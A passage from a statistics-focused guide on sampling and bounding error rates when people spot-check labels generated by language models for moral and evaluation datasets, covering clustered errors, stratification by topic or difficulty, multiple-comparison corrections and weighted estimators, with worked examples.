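Labels can also be related because their items came from the same template or the same written norm. For instance, a model could make the same mistake on two of Wu and colleagues' stories about the same norm. This could also happen with *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) began with 91 scenarios that experts had accepted, and used them as seeds to generate the rest of its 225 items.

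These relationships do not matter if a team draws individual labels at random from the whole dataset. The draw makes the selections independent, so the ordinary formulas hold however the errors are arranged. Whether an adjustment is needed depends on how the sample was drawn. Didenko and colleagues, citing work by Alberto Abadie and others, point out that correlation within groups does not by itself require one.

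The adjustment is necessary when a team selects a few templates and checks many items from each, or when it wants to predict the quality of labels it has yet to generate. For instance, a pilot check of 500 items from 25 templates is a sample of only 25 templates if the full dataset will use hundreds of new ones.

Templates often produce different numbers of items, which increases the design effect. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a formula by Kerry and Bland for this case:

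1 + *r*[(*c*² + 1)*m* − 1]

Here *m* is the average group size and *c* is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by that average. If groups average ten labels and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 when all groups are the same size. If the standard deviation of the group sizes is also ten, the design effect rises to 4.8, and 600 labels give as much information as 125 independent ones.

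### Several judgments on the same label

Suppose three reviewers judge each of 60 labels and the majority verdict is the standard. That gives 60 verdicts, and if none is a rejection, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. Treating the 180 judgments as separate labels would wrongly lower the bound to 1.7%. More reviewers can make each verdict more reliable, but they provide no information about labels that nobody read.

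If the standard is one randomly chosen reviewer's judgment, additional votes on the same label add some precision, and the design effect measures how much. For example, if three reviewers vote on each of 60 labels and the correlation between votes on the same label is 0.5, the 180 votes give as much precision as 90 independent ones.

The same problem is more extreme with repeated answers from a language model. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models each of 225 questions 30 times, at a setting that makes the answers almost identical. Counting every answer separately would have raised the sample size from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so they averaged the answers to each question before comparing models.

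### Calculating an interval for related labels

The simplest solution is to draw scenarios at random and check one randomly chosen label in each. The binomial formulas then apply without adjustment. But someone judging the last step of the wallet story has to read the first four anyway, so judging several labels per scenario often takes less work per label. Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole sentences or images instead of the individual labels within them.

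If reviewers judge whole scenarios, the team can treat each scenario as one observation. It calculates the share of wrong labels in each scenario and averages these shares. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of the number of scenarios.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula that also works for groups of different sizes. It starts with the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for every pair of labels in the same scenario:

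SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*xᵢ* − *p̂*)(*xⱼ* − *p̂*)

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if label *i* is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. Two errors in the same scenario contribute a large positive term, so the standard error grows when errors occur together.

Another option is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of labels. For 60 scenarios, it would draw 60 with replacement, calculate the error rate and repeat this many times to see how much the rate varies. Resampling individual labels would ignore the correlation between labels from the same scenario and usually make the interval too narrow.

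The way errors are spread across scenarios can change the upper bound considerably. Suppose reviewers find 12 errors among 600 labels, an error rate of 2%. If 12 scenarios contain one error each, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points and the approximate upper bound is 2.9%. If two scenarios contain six errors each, the standard error is 1.4 points and the bound is 4.3%.

The 4.3% is unreliable because it depends on only two bad scenarios. Methods like these need many groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 and report that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that clustered standard errors fail in small samples. Sixty scenarios meet the usual minimum, but when errors are rare, most scenarios contain none and provide little information about how errors cluster.

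A more cautious method is to count a scenario as bad if it contains any error and apply the binomial formula to scenarios. With two bad scenarios out of 60, the upper bound is 10.1%. The share of wrong labels cannot exceed the share of scenarios with at least one wrong label, so this also bounds the label error rate. The method requires no estimate of the correlation, but the bound can be very loose. If the 12 errors are in 12 different scenarios, the upper bound is about 30%.

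This method is most useful when reviewers find no errors. The clustered standard error and the error rate in every bootstrap sample are then zero, so both methods give the same misleading interval as the Wald method, from 0% to 0%. Treating the 600 labels as independent gives an upper bound of 0.5%, and assuming a correlation of 0.2 raises it to about 1.4%, but a sample with no errors provides no evidence about the correlation. Counting the 60 scenarios instead gives a bound of 4.9%, which holds even if all ten labels are wrong in every scenario that has an error.

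## Checking each moral topic separately

Wu and colleagues assigned 33,020 labels under Moral Foundations Theory, of which 12,489 are "care" and 1,115 (3.4%) are "sanctity". If every sanctity label were wrong and every other label right, the error rate of the whole dataset would be 3.4%, still within a 5% tolerance.

A random sample of 60 or 200 labels contains too few sanctity labels to bound their error rate tightly. A sample of 60 includes two on average, and about one such sample in eight includes none. A sample of 200 includes about seven. If reviewers find no errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate is 4.9% with 60 labels and 1.5% with 200. For sanctity alone, the bound is about 78% with two labels and 35% with seven.

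Wu and colleagues published one average agreement rate for all six values, 80.3%. If their sample had the same mix of values as the dataset, evaluators could have rejected every sanctity label and still produced that average by accepting 83.1% of the rest. If evaluators judged all ten labels in each of the 60 dilemmas, they saw about 20 sanctity labels. That would be enough to notice a very high error rate, but only if someone counted the verdicts separately for each value.

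Some of Wu and colleagues' conclusions depend on this small group of sanctity labels. The nine models they tested chose sanctity over fairness 57% of the time on average, and the team uses this result to argue that the models' preferences are inconsistent. Suppose 14% of the sanctity labels in those comparisons were wrong, and the models chose the mislabelled action every time. Excluding those cases would lower the 57% to 50%, which means no preference. A random sample of 200 labels with no errors cannot rule out a 14% error rate for sanctity.

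Models' agreement with people varies by topic. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the three best models match the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of ethical labels. Several models exceed 90% on commonsense morality, but none reaches 90% overall, so those models must do worse on some other topics.

### Dividing the sample between topics

A team can control how many labels reviewers check from each topic by drawing a separate random sample from each one, which is called stratified sampling. Proportional allocation gives a topic with 10% of the labels 10% of the checks, while equal allocation gives every topic the same number. The table divides about 200 checks among the six values both ways and gives the upper bound on each value's error rate if reviewers find no errors.

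| Value | Labels in the dataset | Checks, proportional | Upper bound | Checks, equal | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 12,489 | 75 | 3.9% | 33 | 8.7% |
| Liberty | 6,571 | 40 | 7.2% | 33 | 8.7% |
| Fairness | 5,266 | 32 | 8.9% | 33 | 8.7% |
| Loyalty | 5,161 | 31 | 9.2% | 33 | 8.7% |
| Authority | 2,418 | 15 | 18% | 33 | 8.7% |
| Sanctity | 1,115 | 7 | 35% | 33 | 8.7% |

Proportional allocation ensures that the sample includes some sanctity labels, but otherwise it does little for small topics. Equal allocation is better for them because ruling out a 5% error rate takes 59 checked labels with no errors for sanctity, just as it does for care. A team that drew labels at random from the whole dataset would need about 1,750 to get 59 sanctity labels.

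Splitting the checks equally gives each topic only 33, so one error raises a topic's bound from 8.7% to 13.6%. Schwartz's theory has ten values, so each would get only 20 of the 200 checks, and even a value with no errors would have a bound of about 14%.

### Claims about several topics at once

Each of these bounds has a 5% risk of being too low. If a team publishes six of them, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 26%. A reader who relies on the whole table needs all six bounds to be correct at once at least 95% of the time.

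The team can divide the permitted risk among the claims, as it can among repeated attempts. Dividing it equally is called the Bonferroni correction. With six topics, each bound may fail 0.83% of the time instead of 5%, which raises the bound for a topic with 33 clean labels from 8.7% to 13.5%. With ten topics and 20 clean labels in each, the bound rises from 14% to 23%.

The correction is unnecessary if the team fixes a tolerance in advance and accepts the dataset only when every topic passes. Suppose reviewers check 59 labels for each of the six topics, and the team rejects the whole dataset if they find a single error. If any topic has an error rate of 5% or more, the dataset has at most a 5% chance of passing, however well the other topics do, because that topic's sample must contain no errors. But if the team keeps the topics that pass and discards the others, it is making a separate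 claim about each topic, and a reader who wants all of those claims to be true together needs the correction.

An all-or-nothing rule often rejects good datasets. A dataset with a 1% error rate in every topic has only a 3% chance of passing, because all 354 checked labels must be correct. Using the plan (181, 4) for each topic raises the chance of passing to about 80%, but reviewers then have to read 1,086 labels.

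Comparing many topics also makes the topic with the highest observed error rate look worse than it is. If all six values had an error rate of 5%, reviewers would still have a 40% chance of finding four or more errors (12% or higher) among the 33 labels for at least one value. Before concluding that its labels are less accurate, the team should check a new sample of them.

### Forty checks in each of five domains

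*PreAct-Bench*, published in June 2026, used equal allocation, with 200 of its 1,000 action sequences in each of five domains. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences in pairs, one ethical and one with a hidden unethical objective. In one of the unethical sequences, a university publishes its admission criteria, adjusts the weights in its scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with particular faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they make it possible to choose certain candidates in advance.

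The people who rated 40 sequences in each domain saw only the steps before the first openly unethical one. *PreAct-Bench* compares their ratings, converted to a yes or no, with the labels. The human score is F1, which combines the share of flagged sequences that are labeled "unethical" with the share of sequences labeled "unethical" that people flagged. The other columns give Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect.

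| Domain | Human F1 | Agreement among people | Agreement of people with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 0.926 | 0.540 | 0.653 |
| Law and contracts | 0.926 | 0.445 | 0.586 |
| Daily life | 0.916 | 0.439 | 0.702 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.904 | 0.359 | 0.434 |
| Politics | 0.865 | 0.536 | 0.745 |

These scores are high, but they do not give an error rate for the labels. Someone who sees only the early steps may fail to predict the misconduct even when the sequence is labelled correctly. People's judgments of complete sequences, where the misconduct is visible, are closer to a check of the labels. Human scores on complete sequences were lower, from 0.762 in politics to 0.863 in academia and law, which is odd because seeing the misconduct should make the task easier.

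The team also removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3. Some of them may have been careless, but F1 measures agreement with the machine-made labels, so this rule removes the people who disagreed with the labels most. If the labels in one domain were bad, removing these annotators could hide the evidence.

If the 40 sequences in a domain were a random sample and reviewers had accepted every label, the domain's upper bound would be 12 labels, or 6.0%, as in the earlier example of 40 clean labels from 200. A Bonferroni correction, which makes the bounds hold for all five domains at once, would raise each bound to 19 labels, or 9.5%. The bound for the whole benchmark would be only 13 labels out of 1,000, or 1.3%.

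Forty checks per domain are also too few for most comparisons between domains. When accuracy is around 90%, the difference in accuracy between two domains has a margin of error of around ten percentage points. If F1 varies about as much as accuracy does, the gap between politics and academia (0.865 and 0.926) could easily be due to chance.

### Returning to one overall rate

All five domains in *PreAct-Bench* are the same size, so a simple average of their error rates is the error rate of the whole benchmark. When topics differ in size, the team has to weight each one by its share of the dataset. If topic *h* has *N*ₕ of the *N* labels and reviewers reject a share *p̂*ₕ of its sample, the estimate for the whole dataset is

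*p̂* = Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × *p̂*ₕ

Suppose reviewers check 33 labels for each of the six moral foundations. They find eight errors for sanctity, three for authority and one for each of the other four. That is 15 errors in 198 labels, or 7.6%. But most of the errors are in the two smallest topics, so weighting each topic by its size lowers the estimate to 4.2%.

Equal allocation usually makes this overall estimate less precise. Its variance is

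Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ

where *n*ₕ is the number of labels that reviewers check in topic *h*. Care has a weight of 0.378, so the uncertainty about care matters most, and 33 checks leave a lot of it. If all six values had the same error rate, the variance would be 1.43 times that of a proportional sample. The 198 checks would give as precise an overall estimate as 138 labels drawn at random.

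The effect on the upper bound is larger. If all 198 checked labels are correct, the bound for the whole dataset is 3.3%, compared with 1.5% for a proportional sample. The 3.3% comes from the worst case, in which all the mistakes are in care. Care makes up 37.8% of the dataset, and the sample rules out only error rates above 8.7% there, so the bound is 8.7% of 37.8%.

A compromise is to set a minimum number of checks for every topic and add more for the largest topics. Suppose a team checks 75 labels for care and 59 for each of the other topics, 370 in total. If these checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5% or lower for each topic separately and 1.5% for the whole dataset. Checking 59 labels for every topic would take only 16 fewer checks, but the overall bound would be 1.9%. The team can also account for topics where it expects more errors.

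*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger example. MMLU tests language models with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. People wrote the questions, so the results are not direct evidence about machine-made labels. Experts checked 100 random questions per subject, and the team counted a question as an error if it was unclear, did not have exactly one correct answer, or had the wrong answer in the key. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, while the median subject had three.

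The unweighted average error rate across the 57 subjects is 5.9%. Gema and colleagues weighted the subjects by size and estimated 6.49% for the whole exam. The weighted figure is higher mainly because of professional law, which has 1,534 questions and an observed error rate of 18%. Virology has too few questions to affect it much. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.5 percentage points, roughly twice what a random sample of 5,700 questions would have given. Most of that uncertainty comes from professional law, where they checked 100 questions instead of the roughly 620 that proportional allocation would have required.

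Gema and colleagues reported error counts for every subject, including the moral ones. Reviewers found errors in 3 of 100 questions about moral scenarios and 4 of 100 about moral disputes. They found 14 in business ethics, all of them unclear questions rather than wrong answer keys. Business ethics has exactly 100 questions, so the reviewers checked them all and its 14% error rate needs no upper bound.

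### When a topic is too small

Checking every item is often best for a small topic. Zhang and colleagues had people judge all 36 of their sanctity acts, fewer than the 59 clean labels needed to rule out a 5% error rate in a large topic. Even a partial check can bound the error rate fairly tightly in such a small topic. If reviewers had checked 20 of the 36 and found no errors, the hypergeometric upper bound would be three mislabeled acts, or 8.3%.

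People could read all 1,115 sanctity labels in the multi-step dilemmas, though it would take longer. Sorensen and colleagues paid about 21 cents per value for human review. At that price, the whole topic would cost about $240, though longer stories would probably raise the cost.

Reviewers can also merge related topics. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a test of models that interpret images, describes loyalty, authority and sanctity as foundations concerned with group morality. Together they have 8,694 labels in the multi-step dilemmas. If reviewers check 99 of these at random and find no errors, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 3.0%. But only about 13 of the 99 would be sanctity labels, so the bound for sanctity alone would be 21%. Merging therefore helps only if the team is willing to draw conclusions about the group instead of each topic in it. The team should also choose the groups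 before seeing the results, since it could otherwise hide a topic with many errors by merging it with two that have few.

The third option is to pool information, using the results for other topics to improve the estimate for a small one. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) sets out a simple hierarchical model for this. It assumes that the true rates of the topics come from one normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If sampling error in topic *h* has a standard deviation of σₕ, the pooled estimate is

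μ + *B*(*p̂*ₕ − μ), where *B* = τ²/(τ² + σₕ²)

The estimate lies between the topic's own result and the average of all topics. If reviewers have checked many labels in the topic, σₕ is small and *B* is close to 1, so the estimate stays close to the topic's own result. If they have checked few, the estimate moves towards the average. The method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates μ and τ from the data.

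Suppose reviewers find 4 errors in 33 sanctity labels, or 12.1%, and the average over all topics is 5%. The ordinary upper bound for sanctity is about 26%. If the topics' true error rates typically differ from the average by 2 percentage points, the pooled estimate for sanctity is 6.5%, with an upper limit of about 9.5%. If they typically differ by 10 points, the pooled estimate is 11.2%, close to the raw 12.1%. The estimate therefore depends largely on this typical difference, τ, and six topics are too few to estimate τ well.

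*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) tested a more elaborate version on a similar problem, estimating a language model's accuracy on each topic in a larger set of questions. The method combines the topic's own average with a prediction based on the other topics, and its estimates were consistently more accurate than either alone. Its confidence intervals were narrower than those from the topic's own data alone and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

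That is good evidence for pooling when the goal is accurate estimates across many topics, but weaker evidence for a claim about one topic that may be unusual. Intervals can contain the true error rate about 95% of the time across all topics and still miss it for the one where the labelling model has a special weakness. In MMLU, 100 checks were enough to show that virology had an unusually high error rate. With only a handful of checks, pooling would have moved the estimate for virology towards those for the other subjects, most of which had very few errors.

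Moral topics may well differ this much. *MoralCLIP* (2025) presents a model that relates images and text to moral foundations. It used an automatic classifier to label images, and twelve people checked four batches of 50. Cohen's kappa between the classifier and the human majority was 0.451 for care, 0.216 for purity (also called sanctity) and 0.024 for authority, where agreement was hardly better than chance. These figures exaggerate the differences in error rates, because the people also disagreed with each other and kappa tends to be low for rare categories. Still, a team that wants to pool care with authority should first explain why it expects their error rates to be similar. If it cannot, the wider bound from each topic's own sample is safer.

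### Sanctity cases under another label

All of these methods group labels by the value that the models assigned. Checking a sample of the sanctity labels can reveal actions that do not belong there, but even a review of all 1,115 would miss actions about sanctity that the models labelled as care or authority, because those are in other strata.

Even a low error rate among the other labels can mean that the models missed many sanctity cases. If 1% of the 31,905 labels for the other five values should have been sanctity, the models missed 319 cases, or 22% of all true sanctity cases. This could distort a study of how models respond when sanctity is at stake.

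There is some evidence that models overlook sanctity. According to *MM-MoralBench*, most of the models tested did worst on violations of sanctity, which people in an earlier study had rated as the most serious. The models also often classed moral violations as acceptable or as having nothing to do with morality. These models dated from 2024 or earlier and were judging images, so current models labelling text may do better.

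To limit the number of missed cases, reviewers have to check the other strata and record which value they would have chosen. If they only answer "no" to "care", the team can't know whether the right answer was sanctity or fairness. Reviewers using Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no buttons could miss these cases altogether, because an action that is mainly about sanctity may also align with care.

Suppose reviewers check 193 random labels from the other five values and find no missed sanctity cases. The upper bound on missed cases is then 1.5% of all labels for those values, or about 490. If all 1,115 existing sanctity labels are correct, the dataset could still be missing 31% of the true cases. To show that it misses less than a tenth, reviewers would need to check about 770 labels without finding a missed case.

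The labelling models' votes can narrow the search. DeepSeek-V3 chose sanctity 1,325 times, and for at least 210 of those actions the final label was something else. A team could group all the actions with exactly one vote for sanctity into one stratum and have people read them all. It would still need a random sample of the remaining labels, because the votes can't identify cases that all three models missed.

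## Sampling more of the difficult items

Three models labelled each action in Wu and colleagues' dilemmas. A label that all three chose is probably more likely to be right than one that won by two votes to one. A team that expects most errors to be among the split votes may want reviewers to check a larger share of those labels. This can make the estimated error rate much more precise, provided that those labels really are wrong more often and that the team corrects for checking them at a higher rate.

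### Signs of difficulty before review

The team has to sort the labels into easy and hard before reviewers see them, so it needs a sign of difficulty that takes little work to get, such as disagreement between models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with human coders. On texts that divided people, the models agreed with a coder much less often and disagreed with each other much more. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the coding instructions. A reviewer who rejects a label in the hard group may therefore be taking one side of a real dispute, so the choice of standard matters most in that group.

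A team with only one model can ask it the same question several times. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with four models and 2,939 dilemmas from AITA. For all four, dilemmas whose verdicts varied across repeated runs were more likely to get a different verdict when the researchers altered the text. Unstable verdicts therefore suggest which labels to check, though they are not necessarily wrong. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) gets ten answers to each question from a much smaller model to save money, and groups the questions by how much the answers vary.

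The labelling model's confidence may also help identify difficult items. A team can prompt the model for a confidence score or use the probability it assigned to the chosen label. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) ranks items by such a score and divides the ranking into groups of equal size. The assigned label can be another sign of difficulty if the model uses some labels wrongly more often than others.

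An unreliable sign does not bias the estimate as long as reviewers check a random sample from every group. It only wastes checks.

### Dividing the checks between easy and hard items

Suppose stratum *h* has a share *W*ₕ of all labels and a true error rate *p*ₕ, and reviewers check *n*ₕ labels in it. As with moral topics, the team weights each stratum's observed error rate by its share of the dataset, and the variance of the estimate is

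Var(*p̂*) = Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ

With a fixed total of *n* checks, the team wants the division that makes this variance smallest. One more check in stratum *h* lowers the variance by about *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ². If the reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a check there would help. At the best division the reductions are therefore equal, and taking square roots gives

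*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) / Σ *W*ⱼ√(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It gives more checks to strata that are large or contain a substantial mix of right and wrong labels.

Suppose 80% of the labels are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 20% are hard, with a 20% error rate. The overall error rate is 4.8%. With 200 checks, a simple random sample gives a standard error of 1.51 percentage points. Proportional allocation, with 160 easy labels and 40 hard ones, lowers it to 1.41 points. Neyman allocation, with about 100 of each, lowers it to 1.13 points. A team using Neyman allocation would need only 112 checks to match the precision of a simple random sample of 200.

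The error rate is twenty times as high among the hard labels, but each hard label is only about four times as likely to be in the Neyman sample. The quota depends on the standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.4 at an error rate of 20% and 0.1 at 1%. For error rates between 20% and 80%, the standard deviation stays between 0.4 and 0.5. Neyman allocation therefore helps most when one stratum is nearly free of errors, and helps little when errors are common in every stratum.

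This may be why Neyman allocation gained so little in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which audited GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The model was right 80.54% of the time. With 200 checked answers, stratified by the model's confidence, the estimate's typical error was 2.46 points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation, even though the Neyman quotas used the true spread in each stratum, which a real team would not know. Giving every stratum the same number of checks raised the typical error to 4.56 points, because some strata contained very few answers. That is much worse than a simple random sample, which would have had a standard error of about 2.8 points.

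Hard dilemmas may also take longer to review. If each check in stratum *h* takes *c*ₕ minutes, the best quotas are proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*c*ₕ). In the example above, if a hard label took four times as long to check as an easy one, about a third of the checks should go to hard labels instead of half.

### When the extra checks are wasted

The next table compares three ways of dividing 200 checks in the same dataset, where 80% of the labels look easy and 20% look hard.

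| Division of the checks | Standard error if the rates are 1% and 20% | Standard error if both rates are 4.8% | Upper bound if reviewers find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1.51 points | 1.51 points | 1.5% |
| 160 easy, 40 hard | 1.41 points | 1.51 points | 1.5% |
| 100 easy, 100 hard | 1.13 points | 1.76 points | 2.4% |

If the error rate is the same whether or not a label shows the sign of difficulty, the equal split gives a less precise estimate than a random sample. Checking 200 labels this way is then only as precise as checking 147 drawn at random.

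The last column shows the same drawback that equal allocation had for moral topics. After 100 clean checks, the easy stratum could still have an error rate of 3.0%, and it holds 80% of the dataset, so the exact upper bound on the overall error rate is about 2.4%. A team that expects a clean sample and wants the lowest possible bound should therefore not oversample the hard labels, even if it has identified them correctly.

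Neyman allocation also requires the team to guess the error rates it is trying to measure. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) sets its quotas without any pilot labels. If a model gives an item a probability *s* of passing, the item's expected variance is *s*(1 − *s*), and strata with a higher total spread get more checks. This rule can give too few checks to a stratum where the scores are near 0 or 1 but the human verdicts still vary, so every stratum gets at least two.

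Two checks give little protection. Suppose a team assumes an error rate of 0.1% for the easy labels, when the true rate is 5%, and correctly assumes 20% for the hard ones. Neyman allocation would give the easy stratum only 48 of the 200 checks. The standard error would be 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample. It seems safer to assume a fairly high error rate for the easy stratum when setting quotas, since a few unnecessary checks do less harm than checking far too few easy labels.

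Calculating a bound from these samples is harder too. If reviewers find one error among 100 easy labels and 20 among 100 hard ones, the estimate is 4.8%, and adding 1.645 standard errors gives an approximate upper bound of 6.7%. But if the easy stratum's true error rate is 1%, its sample has a 37% chance of containing no errors. The usual formula would then assign that stratum an error rate of zero with no uncertainty, which is the same flaw the Wald interval has. A more cautious method is to calculate an exact bound for each stratum, using half the permitted risk for each, and combine the two. With one and 20 errors, this simple method gives a bound of 10.2%, higher than the 8.3% or so from 10 errors in a simple random sample of 200, even though the stratified estimate is more precise.

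### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

Some teams send reviewers only the items that look hard. In the example, reviewers who checked 200 hard labels would reject about 40 of them, or 20%. Reporting that as the dataset's error rate would overstate it by more than 15 points. A team that checked only confident labels would understate the rate, reporting about 1%.

Oversampling causes a milder version of this bias, which weighting can remove. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 labels, and reviewers check 100 of the 8,000 easy ones and 100 of the 2,000 hard ones. They find one easy error and 20 hard ones. The unweighted rate is 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. Each easy label had a 1 in 80 chance of being checked and each hard label a 1 in 20 chance, so an easy error counts as 80 errors and a hard error as 20. The weighted estimate is 80 + 400 = 480 errors, or 4.8%.

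This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If label *i* had a chance πᵢ of selection, and *x*ᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, the estimated error rate is

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers the labels that reviewers checked. The formula also works when every label has its own chance of selection.

Weighting cannot correct for labels that had no chance of selection, and very small chances are nearly as bad. If reviewers find an error in a label that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, that label adds 1,000 errors to the estimate, so the estimate changes sharply depending on whether the sample includes it.

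A team can also check more of the labels that matter most for its results. Zhang and colleagues used 20 of their 229 acts as anchors in the moral profiles they showed to models, and the machine-made grade matched the human median for 18 of the 20. They then repeated a key comparison without the profiles that used either mismatched act. A team with a larger dataset could have people check every influential label and a sample of the rest. Each influential label would have a selection probability of 1, so it would count once in the weighted total.

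### Stratified checks of relevance labels

The best evidence on how many checks stratification saves comes from research on search engines. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade how relevant documents were to search queries. The three collections they used already had human grades, so the researchers could simulate a spot check by revealing one human grade at a time and comparing the result with the one from all the human grades.

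Each simulation repeatedly drew a stratum with probability proportional to its size, then a random label from that stratum, until the 95% margin of error fell to 0.05. This was proportional allocation, not Neyman allocation. The main quantity was the average distance between the model's grade and the human grade, on a scale with three or four grades.

Merlo and colleagues first tested which features best predicted whether a grade was wrong. The grade itself was the best single predictor for every model and collection, well ahead of the probability the model assigned to it. The models made more mistakes with some grades than with others. Using the probability along with the grade improved the prediction, though often only slightly.

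The largest reduction was 86%, for Qwen3 30B on a collection of newspaper and government documents. A simple random sample needed about 824 human grades on average, while a sample with six strata based on the assigned grade and its probability needed 115. For Mistral 7B on another collection, the same features reduced the number only from 1,016 to between 787 and 817, depending on the number of strata. Strata based on the assigned grade alone reduced the number by between 12% and 76%. Combining the grade with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its output a lower probability, was less reliable. In one case it needed 1,047 human grades where a random sample needed 1,016.

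Stratifying sometimes greatly increased the number of human grades needed to estimate Cohen's kappa. On the collection with the largest savings, estimating kappa for Mistral 7B took 1,298 grades with a random sample, but 3,025 with two strata and 1,782 with three. For Qwen3 30B, three strata raised the number from 950 to 1,512, and the average estimate was 0.130 when the true kappa was 0.211. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the unbalanced strata. The models had labeled over 85% of the documents irrelevant, and estimating kappa requires a fair number of checks from every stratum, including the tiny ones. On the other two collections, stratifying by grade usually reduced the number of human grades needed, by up to 20%.

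A moral dataset with a rare value such as sanctity would be unbalanced in the same way, so a team that wants to report kappa may do better with a random sample. If the team wants the error rate, the assigned value is still a promising way to define strata, because it takes no extra work to obtain and was the most consistent predictor in these tests.

The size of the savings may not carry over. Merlo and colleagues used Wald intervals and recalculated the margin after every new grade. In a dataset with 2% errors, the first 20 labels are all correct about two thirds of the time, and the Wald margin is then zero. A team that hadn't set a minimum sample size would stop checking almost immediately. This was less likely in their study because the models' relevance grades were often wrong, but their tables give average estimates over ten runs and don't show how often the intervals contained the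 true value.

### How many human judgments a good predictor saves

In the relevance tests, the sample grew until the margin was small enough. But a team that has to hire reviewers in advance needs to know the sample size first. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for it. A model rates all *N* items, and people rate a random sample of *n*. The model's ratings serve as predictions, and the human ratings correct them.

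The saving depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Let *n*\* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a model. Solving Kim's variance equation for *n* gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

For a target of *n*\* = 200 and an *R*² of 0.7, people need to rate 65 items if the model rates 2,000. Having the model rate more items cannot reduce that number below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. If *R*² is zero, the model's ratings don't help, and people have to rate all 200.

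A high *R*² is much harder to reach in a spot check, where the outcome to predict is whether a label is wrong. In the earlier example, whether a label is in the easy or the hard group explains only 13% of the variation in that outcome, even though the two groups' error rates are 1% and 20%. Kim's formula then gives about 175 checks instead of 200, the same saving as proportional allocation. An *R*² of 0.7 would require a predictor that separates right labels from wrong ones almost perfectly.

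Kim also considers strata that differ in how well the model predicts people's ratings. In one example, there are two strata of 500 items, with an *R*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To reach the target of 200, people must rate at least 94 items, 33 from the first stratum and 61 from the second. Kim contrasts this with a poor design that needs 195. But sampling both strata at the same rate would need only about 101, so the best division reduces the number of ratings by 7%. The largest reduction from uniform sampling in Kim's comparisons is 12.9%, when the two values of *R*² are 0.8 and 0.1.

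The team has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the team will collect too few human ratings. If the team plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the 65 ratings in the first example are worth about 106 instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The formula also treats human ratings as correct, which Kim considers reasonable only when disagreement between people is noise and not real ambiguity.

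Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, combine a model's predictions with unequal sampling. Their method, confidence-driven inference, estimates quantities such as the share of news articles that lean left. GPT-4o labels every text and then gives the probability that its label is right. People label a text with a chance πᵢ proportional to the square root of its predicted error. This is close to Neyman allocation, because √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is almost √*p* when errors are rare. As human labels come in, the method relearns how confidence relates to error. The estimate of an average is

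θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ [λ*Ĥ*ᵢ + (*H*ᵢ − λ*Ĥ*ᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Here *Ĥ*ᵢ is the model's label, *H*ᵢ is the human label, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the method uses the model's labels, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

Across five estimates involving politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias, 500 human labels combined with GPT-4o's were worth 30% to 319% more than 500 human labels alone. Using GPT-4o's labels alone was risky. They agreed best with people's labels on global warming, yet the estimate they produced there was in the wrong direction.

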